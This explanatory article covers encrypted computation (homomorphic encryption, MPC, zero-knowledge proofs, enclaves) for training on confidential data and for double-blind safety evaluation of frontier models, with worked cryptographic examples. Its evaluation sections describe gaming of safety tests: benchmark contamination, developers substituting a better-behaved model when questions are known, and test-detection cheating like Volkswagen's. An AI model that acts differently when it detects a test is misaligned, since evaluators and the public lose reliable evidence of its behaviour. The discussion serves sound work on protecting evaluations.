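# Computing on encrypted data for AI training and safety evaluation by untrusted parties

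## The parties, their secrets and the ways to protect them

Computing on encrypted data means running a calculation on a computer whose owner cannot see the inputs. Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or sent across a network. It does not normally protect data in use, because a processor has to decrypt the data before computing on it, and whoever runs the machine can then take a copy. Over the last half-century, cryptographers and chip makers have found several ways to protect data in use. These methods matter for artificial intelligence when someone wants to train a model on confidential data using other people's hardware, and when someone wants to test a model whose developer will not hand it over.

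### Two cases

A hospital might want a model that spots tumours in scans. It has years of patient records but no suitable hardware, so it rents computers from a cloud company. The model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. During training, the computer runs a scan through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the process with the next scan. After training, the weights stay fixed, and running the model on a new patient's scan is called inference.

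The hospital is the data owner, which supplies the records that must stay hidden. The cloud company is the operator, which runs the computers and could look inside them. The model owner holds the weights and wants them kept secret. Here the hospital is also the model owner, but if it had hired an AI company to build the model, that company would have weights to hide from both the hospital and the cloud company. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a similar real arrangement from August 2026, when the benchmarking consortium MLCommons put its MedPerf platform on protected Google hardware so that medical models can run on patient data without exposing the data or the models' code. MedPerf tests finished models, however, which is less demanding than training on hidden records.

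In the other case, a government safety institute, the evaluator, wants to know whether a new language model would help someone build a weapon. It has written a safety benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The institute would like to keep the questions secret, and the developer would like to keep the model's weights secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) reports that evaluators usually send their questions through an API, which lets outside software query a model on the developer's own computers. The model owner is therefore also the operator, and it receives every question as plaintext (readable text).

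Developers have strong reasons not to simply give the institute a copy of the weights. When Bucknall and colleagues were writing, the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. A stolen copy is also a security problem, because a thief can use it without the developer's safeguards. Trask, Messing and colleagues say in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

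Bucknall and colleagues define the mutual privacy problem in set notation. Let P_M be what the model owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs from the model owner. Let P_E be what the evaluator wants to keep private and R_M what the model owner needs from the evaluator. The problem arises when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty. The first overlap can include weights, internal activations and training data. The second is less obvious, because a developer does not really need to read the evaluator's questions. It does need assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds and handling its access securely, and the easiest way to get that assurance is to watch what the evaluator does. A technical guarantee about what the evaluator can do might replace the watching.

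### Benchmark contamination

Benchmark contamination occurs when a model has seen the test questions during training, so its score no longer measures what it can do or how it behaves. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student getting full marks after seeing the exam paper in advance.

Benchmark questions can leak into training data without anyone cheating. The developer's servers log the questions, the logs end up in a later training set, and the next model recalls answers it should have had to work out. The analogous failure in a safety test would be a model that refuses the exact benchmark questions but answers slight variants of them. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that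 scores were inflated more as contamination and model size increased. The second finding is more worrying for anyone testing frontier models, because those models tend to be large.

Some developers promise not to keep logs, but outsiders have no obvious way to check, so benchmark makers are cautious. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions. They held back the fully private set, which Bucknall and colleagues attribute to the risk of exposing it through the API.

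An evaluator may need to keep the test method secret as well as the questions. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to infer whether a car was undergoing the official test, and weakened the emission controls when it was not. Volkswagen could do this because it knew the test procedure in detail. Cheating would be easier for an AI developer, which generally knows when a test is under way and controls the system throughout. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves. For example, a good test of cyberattack skills contains material that a security agency would not want on anyone else's servers.

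However, Anthropic said after an outside audit of one of its models that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues concede this and answer that a developer could instead give evaluators deeper access and more information, though the evaluators would have to rediscover some things themselves. That seems right for tests whose result the developer might want to influence, but less clearly so for exploratory work where both sides want to find the same bugs.

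### Three properties that come apart

A "private" or "secure" computation can offer several different guarantees, of which three matter most here. Secrecy of inputs means that neither the operator nor any other unauthorized party learns anything about the data, weights or questions that go in. Correctness means that the result is what the agreed program produces from the agreed inputs. Control over who reads the result means that the output reaches the agreed readers and nobody else.

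These distinctions come from *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), which calls the properties input privacy, output verification and flow governance and illustrates them with a letter. The envelope keeps the postman from reading it, a wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with it, and a safe whose combination only the recipient knows controls who can open it. Flow governance also covers who may change the arrangement. The paper adds input verification, illustrated by the signature on the letter, and output privacy, which means that the recipient cannot work backwards from the result to the inputs. Encryption alone does not provide output privacy. If a researcher asks for the mean weight of newborns in a district that had one birth, a perfectly encrypted calculation will return that baby's weight.

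Each of the three main properties can hold while others fail:

- The hospital encrypts its records and keeps the key. The cloud company trains for a tenth of the agreed time and bills for all of it. It has not seen a single record, and the hospital has a bad model. That is secrecy without correctness.
- The hospital sends its records in plaintext, later repeats the training on borrowed machines and finds that every number matches. The computation was correct. The cloud company still has a copy of the records.
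- The institute sends its questions through the API and marks the answers on its own computers with a secret scoring rule. Only the institute learns the score. But the developer has read the questions, and it may have answered them with a different, better-behaved version of the model, which Bucknall and colleagues name as a real incentive.

An evaluation can also mislead when the laboratory being tested controls which scores are published. In 2025 Singh and colleagues, whom Trask and colleagues cite in the 2026 report, found that one frontier laboratory had tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the top scorer. Every score may have been accurate, but the laboratory chose which one the public saw, and hiding the questions would not have prevented that.

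How much protection a user needs depends on what the other party might do. Cryptographers call a party honest-but-curious if it follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn secrets from the data it handles. A malicious party may also deviate from the protocol by running another program, swapping the model or sending malformed messages. Trask and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they say that an untrustworthy cloud provider can violate "privacy", by looking at the data, or "veracity", by pretending to run one program while running another. An honest-but-curious provider threatens only privacy, while a malicious one threatens both, and its deviations may expose secrets that the protocol would protect if everyone followed it.

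The hospital can often reasonably assume that a large cloud company with contracts and a reputation to lose is honest-but-curious. That assumption is weaker when a developer is running a test that could delay its own product. Even an honest developer can cause accidental contamination through careless logging.

### Four approaches

A privacy claim means little unless it specifies which assets stay hidden, from whom, and on what assumption. Each of four techniques offers a different combination of these.

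Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer calculate on encrypted data (ciphertexts) without the key and return an encrypted result. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result by exchanging messages, without revealing their inputs to one another. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true, for instance that a certain hidden model produced a certain answer, without revealing anything else. An enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the operator cannot read. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a statement of which software is running in the enclave.

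| Approach | What it hides | From whom | What users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHE | Training data or prompts, and the result | The operator | The mathematics of the encryption; the holder of the key; the operator, to run the agreed calculation |
| MPC | Each party's input | The other parties | That no more than an agreed number of parties collude; in weaker versions, that all of them follow the protocol |
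| Zero-knowledge proof | Selected inputs, such as the weights | Whoever checks the proof, but not whoever makes it | The mathematics of the proof; that the proven statement is the one that matters |
| Enclave | Data, weights and questions inside it | The operator and, with suitable software, the other users | The chip maker and its keys; the software inside; physical protection of the chip |

The "from whom" column is the most important one. Zero-knowledge proofs are limited as an auditing tool because the party that makes the proof has to see the whole computation. Bucknall and colleagues point out that two published schemes for zero-knowledge audits both assume that the model owner sees the entire audit, so the schemes protect the weights but not the auditor's questions. Basic FHE doesn't stop an operator from running the wrong calculation on the ciphertexts. MPC and enclaves can protect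 both sides. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantee. How reassuring that is depends on how far one trusts the two companies not to collude.

The approaches also have different performance limits. Trask and colleagues note in the 2020 framework that homomorphic encryption takes heavy computation even for simple tasks, while MPC takes less computation but many more messages. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held that May, describes zero-knowledge proofs as historically many orders of magnitude slower than the inference they verify, though the gap is closing. According to the same summary, current enclave systems are typically impractical for large-scale training or inference with the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes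 of memory.

### The legal demand for outside audits

Outside testing of frontier models has mostly relied on voluntary agreements, so a developer could refuse if it disliked an evaluator's terms, but this is starting to change. On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the third, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The requirement applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

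The auditor checks compliance with the act, which *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains largely means checking whether a company keeps to its own published safety framework. The audit clause does not prescribe any test of the model. It also lets the developer forbid note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises, so a lawful audit could involve no cryptography. Still, the framework has to cover both the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the security of unreleased weights, which are in tension. The audit clause has a provision for the developer's trade secrets but none for an auditor's test questions.

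*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study by the British think tank RUSI, reports that developers currently restrict access because of security concerns and that evaluators lack the information to do their job. Public bodies have begun to look at technical remedies. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with the nonprofit OpenMined on evaluations that protect the assets of both developers and data owners.

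### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematics can only partly settle whether these remedies work. If its assumptions hold, a proof can show that an operator learns nothing from a ciphertext, or that a calculation requires at least a certain amount of resources. It does not show that a programmer implemented the scheme correctly, or how many seconds an answer takes. Experiments measure accuracy and the slowdown factor, which is the time a protected computation takes divided by the time the same computation takes unprotected. These figures apply to the models and machines tested, which are usually far smaller than those at the frontier, and extending them to larger systems requires separate justification.

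Commercial use of enclaves is evidence that customers can run real workloads at a price they accept. It is weak evidence of security, because successful spying can go undetected. Successful attacks by researchers are more informative about security. Arguments about evaluation itself instead concern how much anyone can conclude from a model's answers without seeing its internals, however well the questions were protected.

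Pilots show whether two organisations with something to lose will go through with such an evaluation. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that in the 2026 trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. One such trial cannot establish that a determined cheat would have failed. Pilots can also reveal practical obstacles that no proof would. Citing earlier enclave pilots, Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for the organisations involved, write that the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review rather than the cost of computing.

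## How a computer can calculate on data it cannot read

The secrecy of most modern fully homomorphic encryption rests on a puzzle called learning with errors. One person picks a secret list of whole numbers and publishes many equations about it, each of them slightly wrong, and another person has to find the list. Regev, in *The Learning with Errors Problem*, gives an example with four unknowns. It uses arithmetic modulo 17, in which numbers wrap round to 0 on reaching 17, much as hours do on a clock. Two of the equations are:

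14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 8 (mod 17)

13s₁ + 14s₂ + 14s₃ + 6s₄ ≈ 16 (mod 17)

Each right-hand side may be off by 1. The secret is (0, 13, 9, 11), which makes the first left-hand side 7 and the second 0, the number after 16 in arithmetic modulo 17.

### Why learning with errors seems hard

If the equations were exact, anyone could solve them by Gaussian elimination, the school method of subtracting multiples of one equation from another until a single unknown is left. Errors ruin this method because each subtraction multiplies and combines them, and modulo 17 they soon grow large enough to leave no information in the equation. The difficulty also depends on the wrapping round. Boddeti points out in *Encrypted Machine Learning* that noisy equations in ordinary real numbers are easy to solve with least squares (the usual way of fitting a line through scattered points), but nobody knows an efficient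 method for the modular version.

Regev thinks that no efficient algorithm exists, partly because the best algorithm known when he wrote, around 2010, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, and quantum computers do not seem to help. Another reason is that the special case with modulus 2 is an older problem that learning theorists have studied extensively and widely believe to be hard.

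Regev's most important reason for thinking that learning with errors is hard is a proof about lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space of many dimensions. When there are hundreds of dimensions, even estimating roughly how close together the points can lie seems very hard. The proof shows that anyone who could solve random instances of learning with errors could also solve lattice problems of this kind, including the hardest cases. For moduli of moderate size, it needs a slightly less standard assumption, for example that the lattice problems are hard for quantum computers too. Learning with errors is therefore proven hard only under these assumptions. Boddeti's slides label the problem NP-hard, which is a stronger claim than Regev makes.

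Practical schemes use a more compact variant called ring learning with errors. In the original puzzle, n equations in n unknowns need n² random coefficients. In the ring variant, one row of n random numbers determines the others. Each new row shifts the previous one along by a place and flips the sign of the number that wraps round. This is the same as multiplying polynomials under the rule that Xⁿ equals −1, which computers can do quickly. *The Hardness of LWE and Ring-LWE* (Balbás, 2021) gives efficiency as the reason for the change, since the plain version needs large keys and long computation times. The ring variant's security is somewhat less certain. Regev knew of no way to exploit the extra structure, but thought the corresponding lattice problems might be easier than the general ones.

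### A toy ciphertext

The puzzle can be turned into an encryption scheme. Suppose, for example, that the data owner wants to encrypt whole numbers from 0 to 9. It chooses the modulus 1,000, a scale of 100 and the secret key (3, 7). To encrypt 2, it picks two random numbers, 12 and 45, and computes 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351. It then adds the message times the scale (2 × 100 = 200) and a small random noise of 4, which gives 555. The ciphertext is a = (12, 45) and b = 555.

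Anyone with the key can recompute 351 and subtract it from 555 to get 204. Rounding to the nearest hundred gives 200, so the message is 2. An operator without the key sees only one more noisy equation about the key.

The operator adds two hidden numbers by adding their ciphertexts part by part. It multiplies a hidden number by a known one by multiplying every part of the ciphertext by the known number. The table shows what happens to an encrypted 2 and an encrypted 3.

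| Calculation | a | b | After removing the key's part | Noise | Read as | Correct answer modulo 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (12, 45) | 555 | 204 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (80, 21) | 690 | 303 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 + 3 | (92, 66) | 245 | 507 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| (2 + 3) × 7 | (644, 462) | 715 | 549 | 49 | 5 | 5 |
| (2 + 3) × 8 | (736, 528) | 960 | 56 | 56 | 1 | 0 |

The noise grows along with the calculation. Decryption works as long as the noise stays below 50, half the scale, so multiplying by 7 still works because it raises the noise only to 49. Multiplying by 8 should give 40, which is 0 modulo 10, but the noise reaches 56 and the result rounds to 1. The operator gets no warning of the error, because it cannot see the noise either.

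Because encryption uses random numbers, the owner can encrypt 2 many times and get a different ciphertext each time. Gentry explains why this is necessary in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*. If 2 always produced the same ciphertext, an operator that could encrypt numbers itself could test its guesses by encrypting them and comparing the results with the owner's ciphertexts. With a good scheme, the operator cannot tell whether two ciphertexts contain the same message.

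The operator can still change the message. If the operator adds 100 to b, the hidden number goes up by 1, even though the operator never learns that number. Computing on ciphertexts depends on this malleability, but it also means that encryption alone does not ensure that the result is correct.

The toy key is useless in practice because a laptop could try all million possible keys. For comparison, the encrypted-training system in *ReBoot* (Pirillo and Colombo, 2026) uses polynomials with 2¹⁶ or 2¹⁷ coefficients and a scale of at least 2⁴⁹.

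### Multiplying two ciphertexts

Addition and multiplication are enough to build any program. Gentry notes that for bits x and y, AND is xy, NOT is 1 − x, and OR is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). But the programmer must lay out the calculation in advance as a fixed network of these steps, because the operator cannot choose between branches based on values it cannot see. An encrypted search must process every file, since skipping half of them would reveal that the answer was not in that half.

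Multiplying two hidden numbers takes more work than multiplying a hidden number by a known one. Let the key be a single number s, and write Δ for the scale, m for a message and e for its noise. Decrypting the two ciphertexts would give:

b₁ − a₁s = Δm₁ + e₁

b₂ − a₂s = Δm₂ + e₂

Multiplying these equations together gives:

b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s² = Δ²m₁m₂ + Δ(m₁e₂ + m₂e₁) + e₁e₂

The operator knows the a's and b's, so it can compute all three coefficients on the left. The right side contains the desired product, m₁m₂. But the ciphertext now has three parts and needs s² to decrypt, and the scale has grown from Δ to Δ².

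Relinearization removes s². Before the calculation starts, the data owner gives the operator an encryption of s² under the key s. The operator multiplies this by a₁a₂ and adds the result to the other two parts, which leaves an ordinary two-part ciphertext. But a₁a₂ may be nearly as large as the modulus, and multiplying the noise by it would destroy the message. The owner therefore encrypts P × s² for some large number P, using a modulus P times larger, and the operator divides the product by P to shrink the noise.

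Relinearization is one use of a general operation called key switching. Anyone who has an encryption of one key under another can convert ciphertexts from the first key to the second without learning either key.

Rescaling removes the excess scale. In the toy example, with the modulus raised to 10,000,000, the hidden values 204 and 303 multiply to 61,812, at a scale of 10,000. The operator divides the ciphertext by 100 and rounds. The hidden value becomes about 618 at the usual scale of 100, which reads as 6. The noise has grown from 4 and 3 in the two messages to 18 in the product, and rounding the parts of the ciphertext can add as much as 5.5 more with the key (3, 7). Larger numbers in the key would magnify the rounding errors, which is one reason designers choose small ones.

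Rescaling also divides the modulus by 100, to 100,000. Rescaling after a second multiplication reduces it to 1,000, which is too small to hold another product at a scale of 10,000. Tang's *CKKS Homomorphic Encryption Part 2* describes the moduli as a ladder, q₀, q₀Δ, q₀Δ² and so on up to q₀Δᴸ, and a ciphertext's level is its position on it. Multiplying two ciphertexts produces one a level below the lower of the two, but addition uses no levels.

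The number of levels a program needs depends on its multiplicative depth, the largest number of multiplications that must follow one another. Multiplying eight numbers one after another has a depth of seven. Multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs until one number remains, also takes seven multiplications but has a depth of three. Designers of encrypted programs try hard to find such rearrangements, because more levels require a larger modulus and make every operation slower.

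### Running decryption inside the encryption

A ciphertext can go through only a limited number of operations before it needs refreshing, and a long enough calculation will reach that limit, whatever it is. The data owner could then decrypt the intermediate results, encrypt them again and send them back, but it would have to stay online throughout. Bootstrapping lets the operator refresh the ciphertexts itself.

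It works because decryption is also a calculation. In the toy scheme, it takes a ciphertext and a key, then multiplies, subtracts and rounds. The owner encrypts the key and gives the result to the operator, who already has the worn-out ciphertext as ordinary numbers, such as a = (92, 66) and b = 245. The operator can then run the decryption steps homomorphically, using the encrypted key values 3 and 7. This produces an encryption of 5, the number that normal decryption would output, and the operator never sees the 5 or the key.

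In the toy scheme, the final rounding discards the old noise of 7, so the new ciphertext contains only the noise added by the decryption steps. If those steps are shallow enough to leave room for at least one more multiplication, the operator can alternate between calculating and refreshing indefinitely. If the owner encrypts the key under itself so that one key can be used throughout, the security argument must also assume that publishing this encryption is safe.

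Gentry's analogy for homomorphic encryption is a jeweller who gives her workers gold inside locked gloveboxes, so that they can shape it but not steal it. The gloves stiffen after a minute, but one box fits inside another through a slot. If the second box already contains the first one's key, a worker can push the first box in, unlock it there and continue with the second box's gloves.

The idea of homomorphic encryption dates from 1978, when Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos suggested that computing freely on encrypted data might be possible. According to Gentry, they could not find a secure scheme. Gentry built the first one in 2009, but its security rested on quite strong assumptions, and Regev listed as an open question whether learning with errors could support such a scheme instead. Brakerski and Vaikuntanathan showed in 2011 that it could, and in 2011–12 they and Gentry designed a levelled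 scheme that needs no bootstrapping if the depth of the computation is known in advance. Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song introduced CKKS in 2017, and Cheon, Han and colleagues added bootstrapping to it in 2018. Later methods have made that bootstrapping faster by several orders of magnitude, according to *EvalRound+ Bootstrapping and its Rigorous Analysis for CKKS Scheme*.

### CKKS and packing

CKKS is now the main scheme for encrypted machine learning (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026, *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*). Unlike the toy scheme, it treats noise as another rounding error. Neural networks already use approximate numbers, so a result of 0.7501 instead of 0.75 rarely matters. Earlier schemes based on exact whole numbers force designers to round all data and weights to integers. Pirillo and Colombo say this complicates the design and makes models less accurate.

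CKKS can also pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext by storing them as the values of a polynomial at chosen points. For example, the polynomial 3 + X stores 4 and 2, its values at X = 1 and X = −1. At the same points, 1 + 2X stores 3 and −1. The product of the two polynomials is 3 + 7X + 2X², which stores 12 and −2, so one polynomial multiplication has done two ordinary multiplications, 4 × 3 and 2 × −1.

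CKKS evaluates polynomials at complex points, and a polynomial with N coefficients has N/2 slots, each holding a separate number. With N = 2¹⁶, a single ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers, and one addition or multiplication acts on all of them at once.

Programs often need to combine numbers in different slots, so CKKS also has rotation, which moves every number along by a chosen number of slots. In the small example, replacing X with −X turns 3 + X into 3 − X, whose values at 1 and −1 are 2 and 4, so the two numbers swap places. CKKS rotates its slots with a similar substitution. The substitution also changes the key, so the operator has to switch the ciphertext back to the original key, using a rotation key that the data owner supplied beforehand. This switch makes rotations require far more computation than additions. Lim and colleagues rank rotations with multiplications of two ciphertexts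 as the most computationally demanding operations after bootstrapping.

### How CKKS regains its levels

Bootstrapping in CKKS takes a ciphertext at level 0 and returns one at a higher level, with nearly the same content. Tang breaks it into these steps:

1. The operator relabels the ciphertext as one with a much larger modulus, without changing any of its numbers. This changes what it decrypts to. In the toy scheme, decrypting the encrypted 5 involves 245 − 738 = −493, and wrapping round at 1,000 turns this into 507. With a larger modulus, the wrapping no longer happens at 1,000. In general, a ciphertext that contained m now contains m + q₀t, where q₀ is the old modulus and t is an unknown whole number, small because the key is small.
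2. The unwanted multiples of q₀ are in the coefficients of the hidden polynomial, while CKKS calculates on slots. The operator therefore moves the coefficients into slots, which takes only a multiplication by known matrices.
3. The operator removes the multiples of q₀. If q₀ is 1,000, it needs a function that returns 20 whether the input is 20, 1,020 or 3,020. No simple polynomial does this, but a sine wave repeats in the right way, and (q₀/2π) × sin(2πx/q₀) gives about 19.95 for all three inputs. The approximation is good only when m is much smaller than q₀, so designers leave a wide margin.
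4. The operator moves the results back from slots to coefficients.

The sine must also be computed using only additions and multiplications. A direct series would need very high powers to cover the required range, so the operator approximates the complex exponential of ix/2ᵏ with a short series, which is accurate because the input is small. Squaring the result k times approximates the exponential of ix, whose imaginary part is the sine of x.

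These steps also use up levels. If there are L levels in total and bootstrapping takes d of them, the refreshed ciphertext is at level L − d. *EvalRound Algorithm in CKKS Bootstrapping* explains that, with most practical settings, the remaining modulus is far smaller than the one bootstrapping started with. Only a limited number of multiplications can therefore follow before the next refresh.

None of this removes the error. The toy scheme can discard noise because its messages lie 100 apart, so a value of 507 can only mean 5. A CKKS message can be any real number, so there is nothing to round to, and a hidden 2.04 might be exact or might be 2 with an error of 0.04. In the notation of *D-3.13 Modulus Bootstrapping*, a chapter of an online textbook, raising the modulus turns ΔM + E into ΔM + E + q₀K, where E is the error. The later steps remove q₀K but leave E in place. Pirillo and Colombo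 call the procedure approximate bootstrapping because it extends the calculation without reducing the noise.

Errors accumulate over the many steps of training, but training also keeps correcting the weights, so later steps can partly undo small errors in them. A calculation without such feedback has to start with enough spare precision to last until the end.

### Table look-ups with TFHE

TFHE, the main alternative for this kind of work, usually encrypts one small value at a time, such as a single bit or a number a few bits long. Its bootstrapping resets the noise in the ciphertext and applies a look-up table to the encrypted value in the same operation.

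In the toy example, the table has 1,000 positions, and positions 450 to 549 all hold the answer for an input of 5. The operator uses the encrypted key to rotate the table by the hidden value, 507, and takes the entry that arrives at the front. The entry is encrypted, so the operator cannot tell which one it has. A hidden value of 498 would have produced the same answer, so the old noise disappears.

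A table can hold any function of a small input, including functions with sharp corners or jumps that polynomials approximate poorly. But TFHE does not pack many numbers into a ciphertext. Pirillo and Colombo say that encrypted training with TFHE has therefore had to run its operations one after another, which makes it prohibitively slow. CKKS suits a network with millions of weights better, provided the network does not need exact versions of functions with corners or jumps.

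### One layer of a neural network

A typical neural-network layer multiplies a list of inputs by a matrix of weights, then applies a fixed function, called an activation function, to each result. Without activation functions, a stack of layers could be replaced by a single matrix multiplication.

Suppose the encrypted inputs are (0.1, 0.2) and the rows of the weight matrix are (1, 2) and (−3, −1). The correct results are 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 and −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5. CKKS can only multiply slot by slot, so the operator works along the diagonals of the matrix:

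- It multiplies the inputs (0.1, 0.2) by the main diagonal (1, −1) to get (0.1, −0.2).
- It rotates the inputs to (0.2, 0.1) and multiplies them by the other diagonal (2, −3) to get (0.4, −0.3).
- It adds the two lists to get (0.5, −0.5).

A larger square matrix has as many diagonals as rows, and a naive program would need a separate rotation for almost every diagonal. Lim and colleagues list several ways to use fewer rotations. One, called baby-step giant-step, splits long rotations into combinations of a few shared ones. For 1,024 diagonals, it can reduce the number of rotations from 1,023 to about 62.

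In this example the operator can read the weights, as a company running its own model for a customer could. When a data owner trains a model in secret, the weights are encrypted too. Pirillo and Colombo put a whole weight matrix into one ciphertext and repeated copies of the inputs into another, so that a single multiplication produces all the products. The operator then adds up the products that belong together. It can sum eight numbers with three rotations, by shifting the list four places and adding the shifted list to the original, then repeating this on the result with a shift of two places and then one.

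In Pirillo and Colombo's system, summing down the columns of the packed matrix uses one level in total, and summing along the rows uses two, because the operator also has to blank out unwanted slots. The two kinds of sum arrange their results differently, so the system alternates them from layer to layer to leave each layer's output arranged as the next layer needs.

The activation function is harder to compute. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Since the operator cannot see which numbers are negative, it needs a polynomial instead. Pirillo and Colombo use z² + z, which uses up one level. For the results above, it turns 0.5 into 0.75 and −0.5 into −0.25, where ReLU would give 0.5 and 0. This approximation is crude and gets much worse further from 0. At z = −10, the polynomial gives 90 instead of 0. A network can still learn with such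 a function if training uses it from the start and the network's values stay in a modest range.

Lim and colleagues describe two groups of systems for adapting a finished model. One group replaces the model's functions with ones that take less computation, then retrains the model. The other closely approximates the original functions, which works with existing models but generally requires higher-degree polynomials and therefore more levels.

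Language models also use softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive proportions that add up to 1. This is a further difficulty because it requires exponentials and division. The operator can approximate eˣ by (1 + x/128)¹²⁸, which takes seven squarings and gives 2.708 instead of 2.718 when x is 1. For division, it can use Newton's method, which improves a guess g at 1/a by replacing it with g(2 − ag) and uses more levels each round. With a = 0.8 and a first guess of 1, the next guesses are 1.2 and 1.248, approaching the true value of 1.25.

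Some designs avoid part of this computation by changing the model. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a language model that replaces softmax with a function of the distance between two lists of numbers, so the operator never has to divide. It also uses functional bootstrapping, a newer form of the CKKS refresh that applies an activation function while it restores the levels. TFHE's table look-up also combines a refresh with a function, but functional bootstrapping processes a whole ciphertext of packed numbers at a time.

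## What theory says about depth, cost and control of the result

Some limits on encrypted computation are theorems, which will apply to any future scheme as long as their conditions hold. Others apply only to the schemes that cryptographers know how to build, or are engineering obstacles that better chips and programs could reduce. Anyone deciding whether to wait for the technology to improve needs to know which kind of limit they face.

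### Depth and the size of ciphertexts

Evaluating a polynomial of degree 31 takes at least five multiplications in sequence. Addition never raises a polynomial's degree, and multiplying two polynomials adds their degrees, so each successive multiplication can at most double the highest degree reached so far. Four multiplications in sequence therefore reach at most degree 16, and five reach at most 32. Five are enough for x³¹. While the operator computes x², x⁴, x⁸ and x¹⁶ by repeated squaring, it also computes x³, x⁷ and x¹⁵, and the fifth step multiplies x¹⁵ by x¹⁶.

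By this theorem, a 12-layer network that uses a polynomial of degree 31 as the activation function in every layer needs at least 60 levels for the activations, plus about 12 more for multiplying by the weights. Some exact schemes, whose messages belong to a finite number system, can sometimes use fewer levels. Gentry, Halevi and Smart point out in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Polylog Overhead* that an operation related to rotation can sometimes raise all the packed values to a high power with hardly any extra noise. CKKS, which works with real and complex numbers, has no such shortcut.

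In the known levelled schemes, the modulus grows with the number of levels, though no theorem shows that every possible scheme must work this way. A larger modulus with the same noise makes learning with errors easier to solve, so the designer has to use longer polynomials to compensate. For example, if each polynomial has 2¹⁶ coefficients and the modulus has 1,500 bits, a ciphertext of two polynomials takes up about 25 megabytes. That is 750 bytes for each of the 32,768 numbers it holds, compared with two or four bytes in an ordinary program. Doubling the levels roughly doubles both the bits in the modulus and the number of coefficients, so the ciphertext grows to nearly 100 megabytes. It also holds twice as many numbers, so a program that can fill it uses only twice as much memory per number.

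Bootstrapping allows encrypted computations of any depth, but it is slow and takes a lot of computation. Jain, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *New Techniques for Fast and Shallow FHE Bootstrapping and Beyond*, call this the main barrier to practical FHE. It is an engineering obstacle, and it has been shrinking. Bootstrapping also creates a gap in the security proof, which faster hardware cannot close.

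### Circular security

Under the usual definition, encryption is secure if an attacker who chooses two messages cannot tell which of them a ciphertext contains. An attacker who doesn't know the secret key cannot choose it as a message, so the definition does not cover encryptions of the key. Bootstrapping with a single key requires the data owner to publish such an encryption, and the assumption that this is safe is called circular security.

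Ordinary security does not imply circular security. Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *SoK*, give a simple counterexample. They modify a secure scheme so that its encryption program outputs the key in plaintext whenever the message is the key. The scheme remains secure for ordinary messages, but publishing an "encryption" of the key reveals the key. This example is contrived, but cryptographers have found more sophisticated ones, including schemes that encrypt one bit at a time and schemes that fail only when several keys encrypt one another in a loop.

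The data owner can avoid assuming circular security by encrypting each key in a chain under the next. The chain never loops back, so learning with errors is enough to prove it secure. But the owner must decide in advance how many refreshes the operator will need and supply separate key material for each. This is possible for one run through a network of known depth, but awkward for a long training run whose length isn't fixed. The circular security assumption therefore affects how much key material the owner has to send more than what the operator can compute.

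Many systems rely on the circular security assumption even if they never bootstrap. Relinearization uses an encryption of s² under s, and rotation uses an encryption of a rearranged key under the original one. Both messages depend on the key that encrypts them. A designer can avoid this assumption by using a new key at each level, but a single key is far more convenient.

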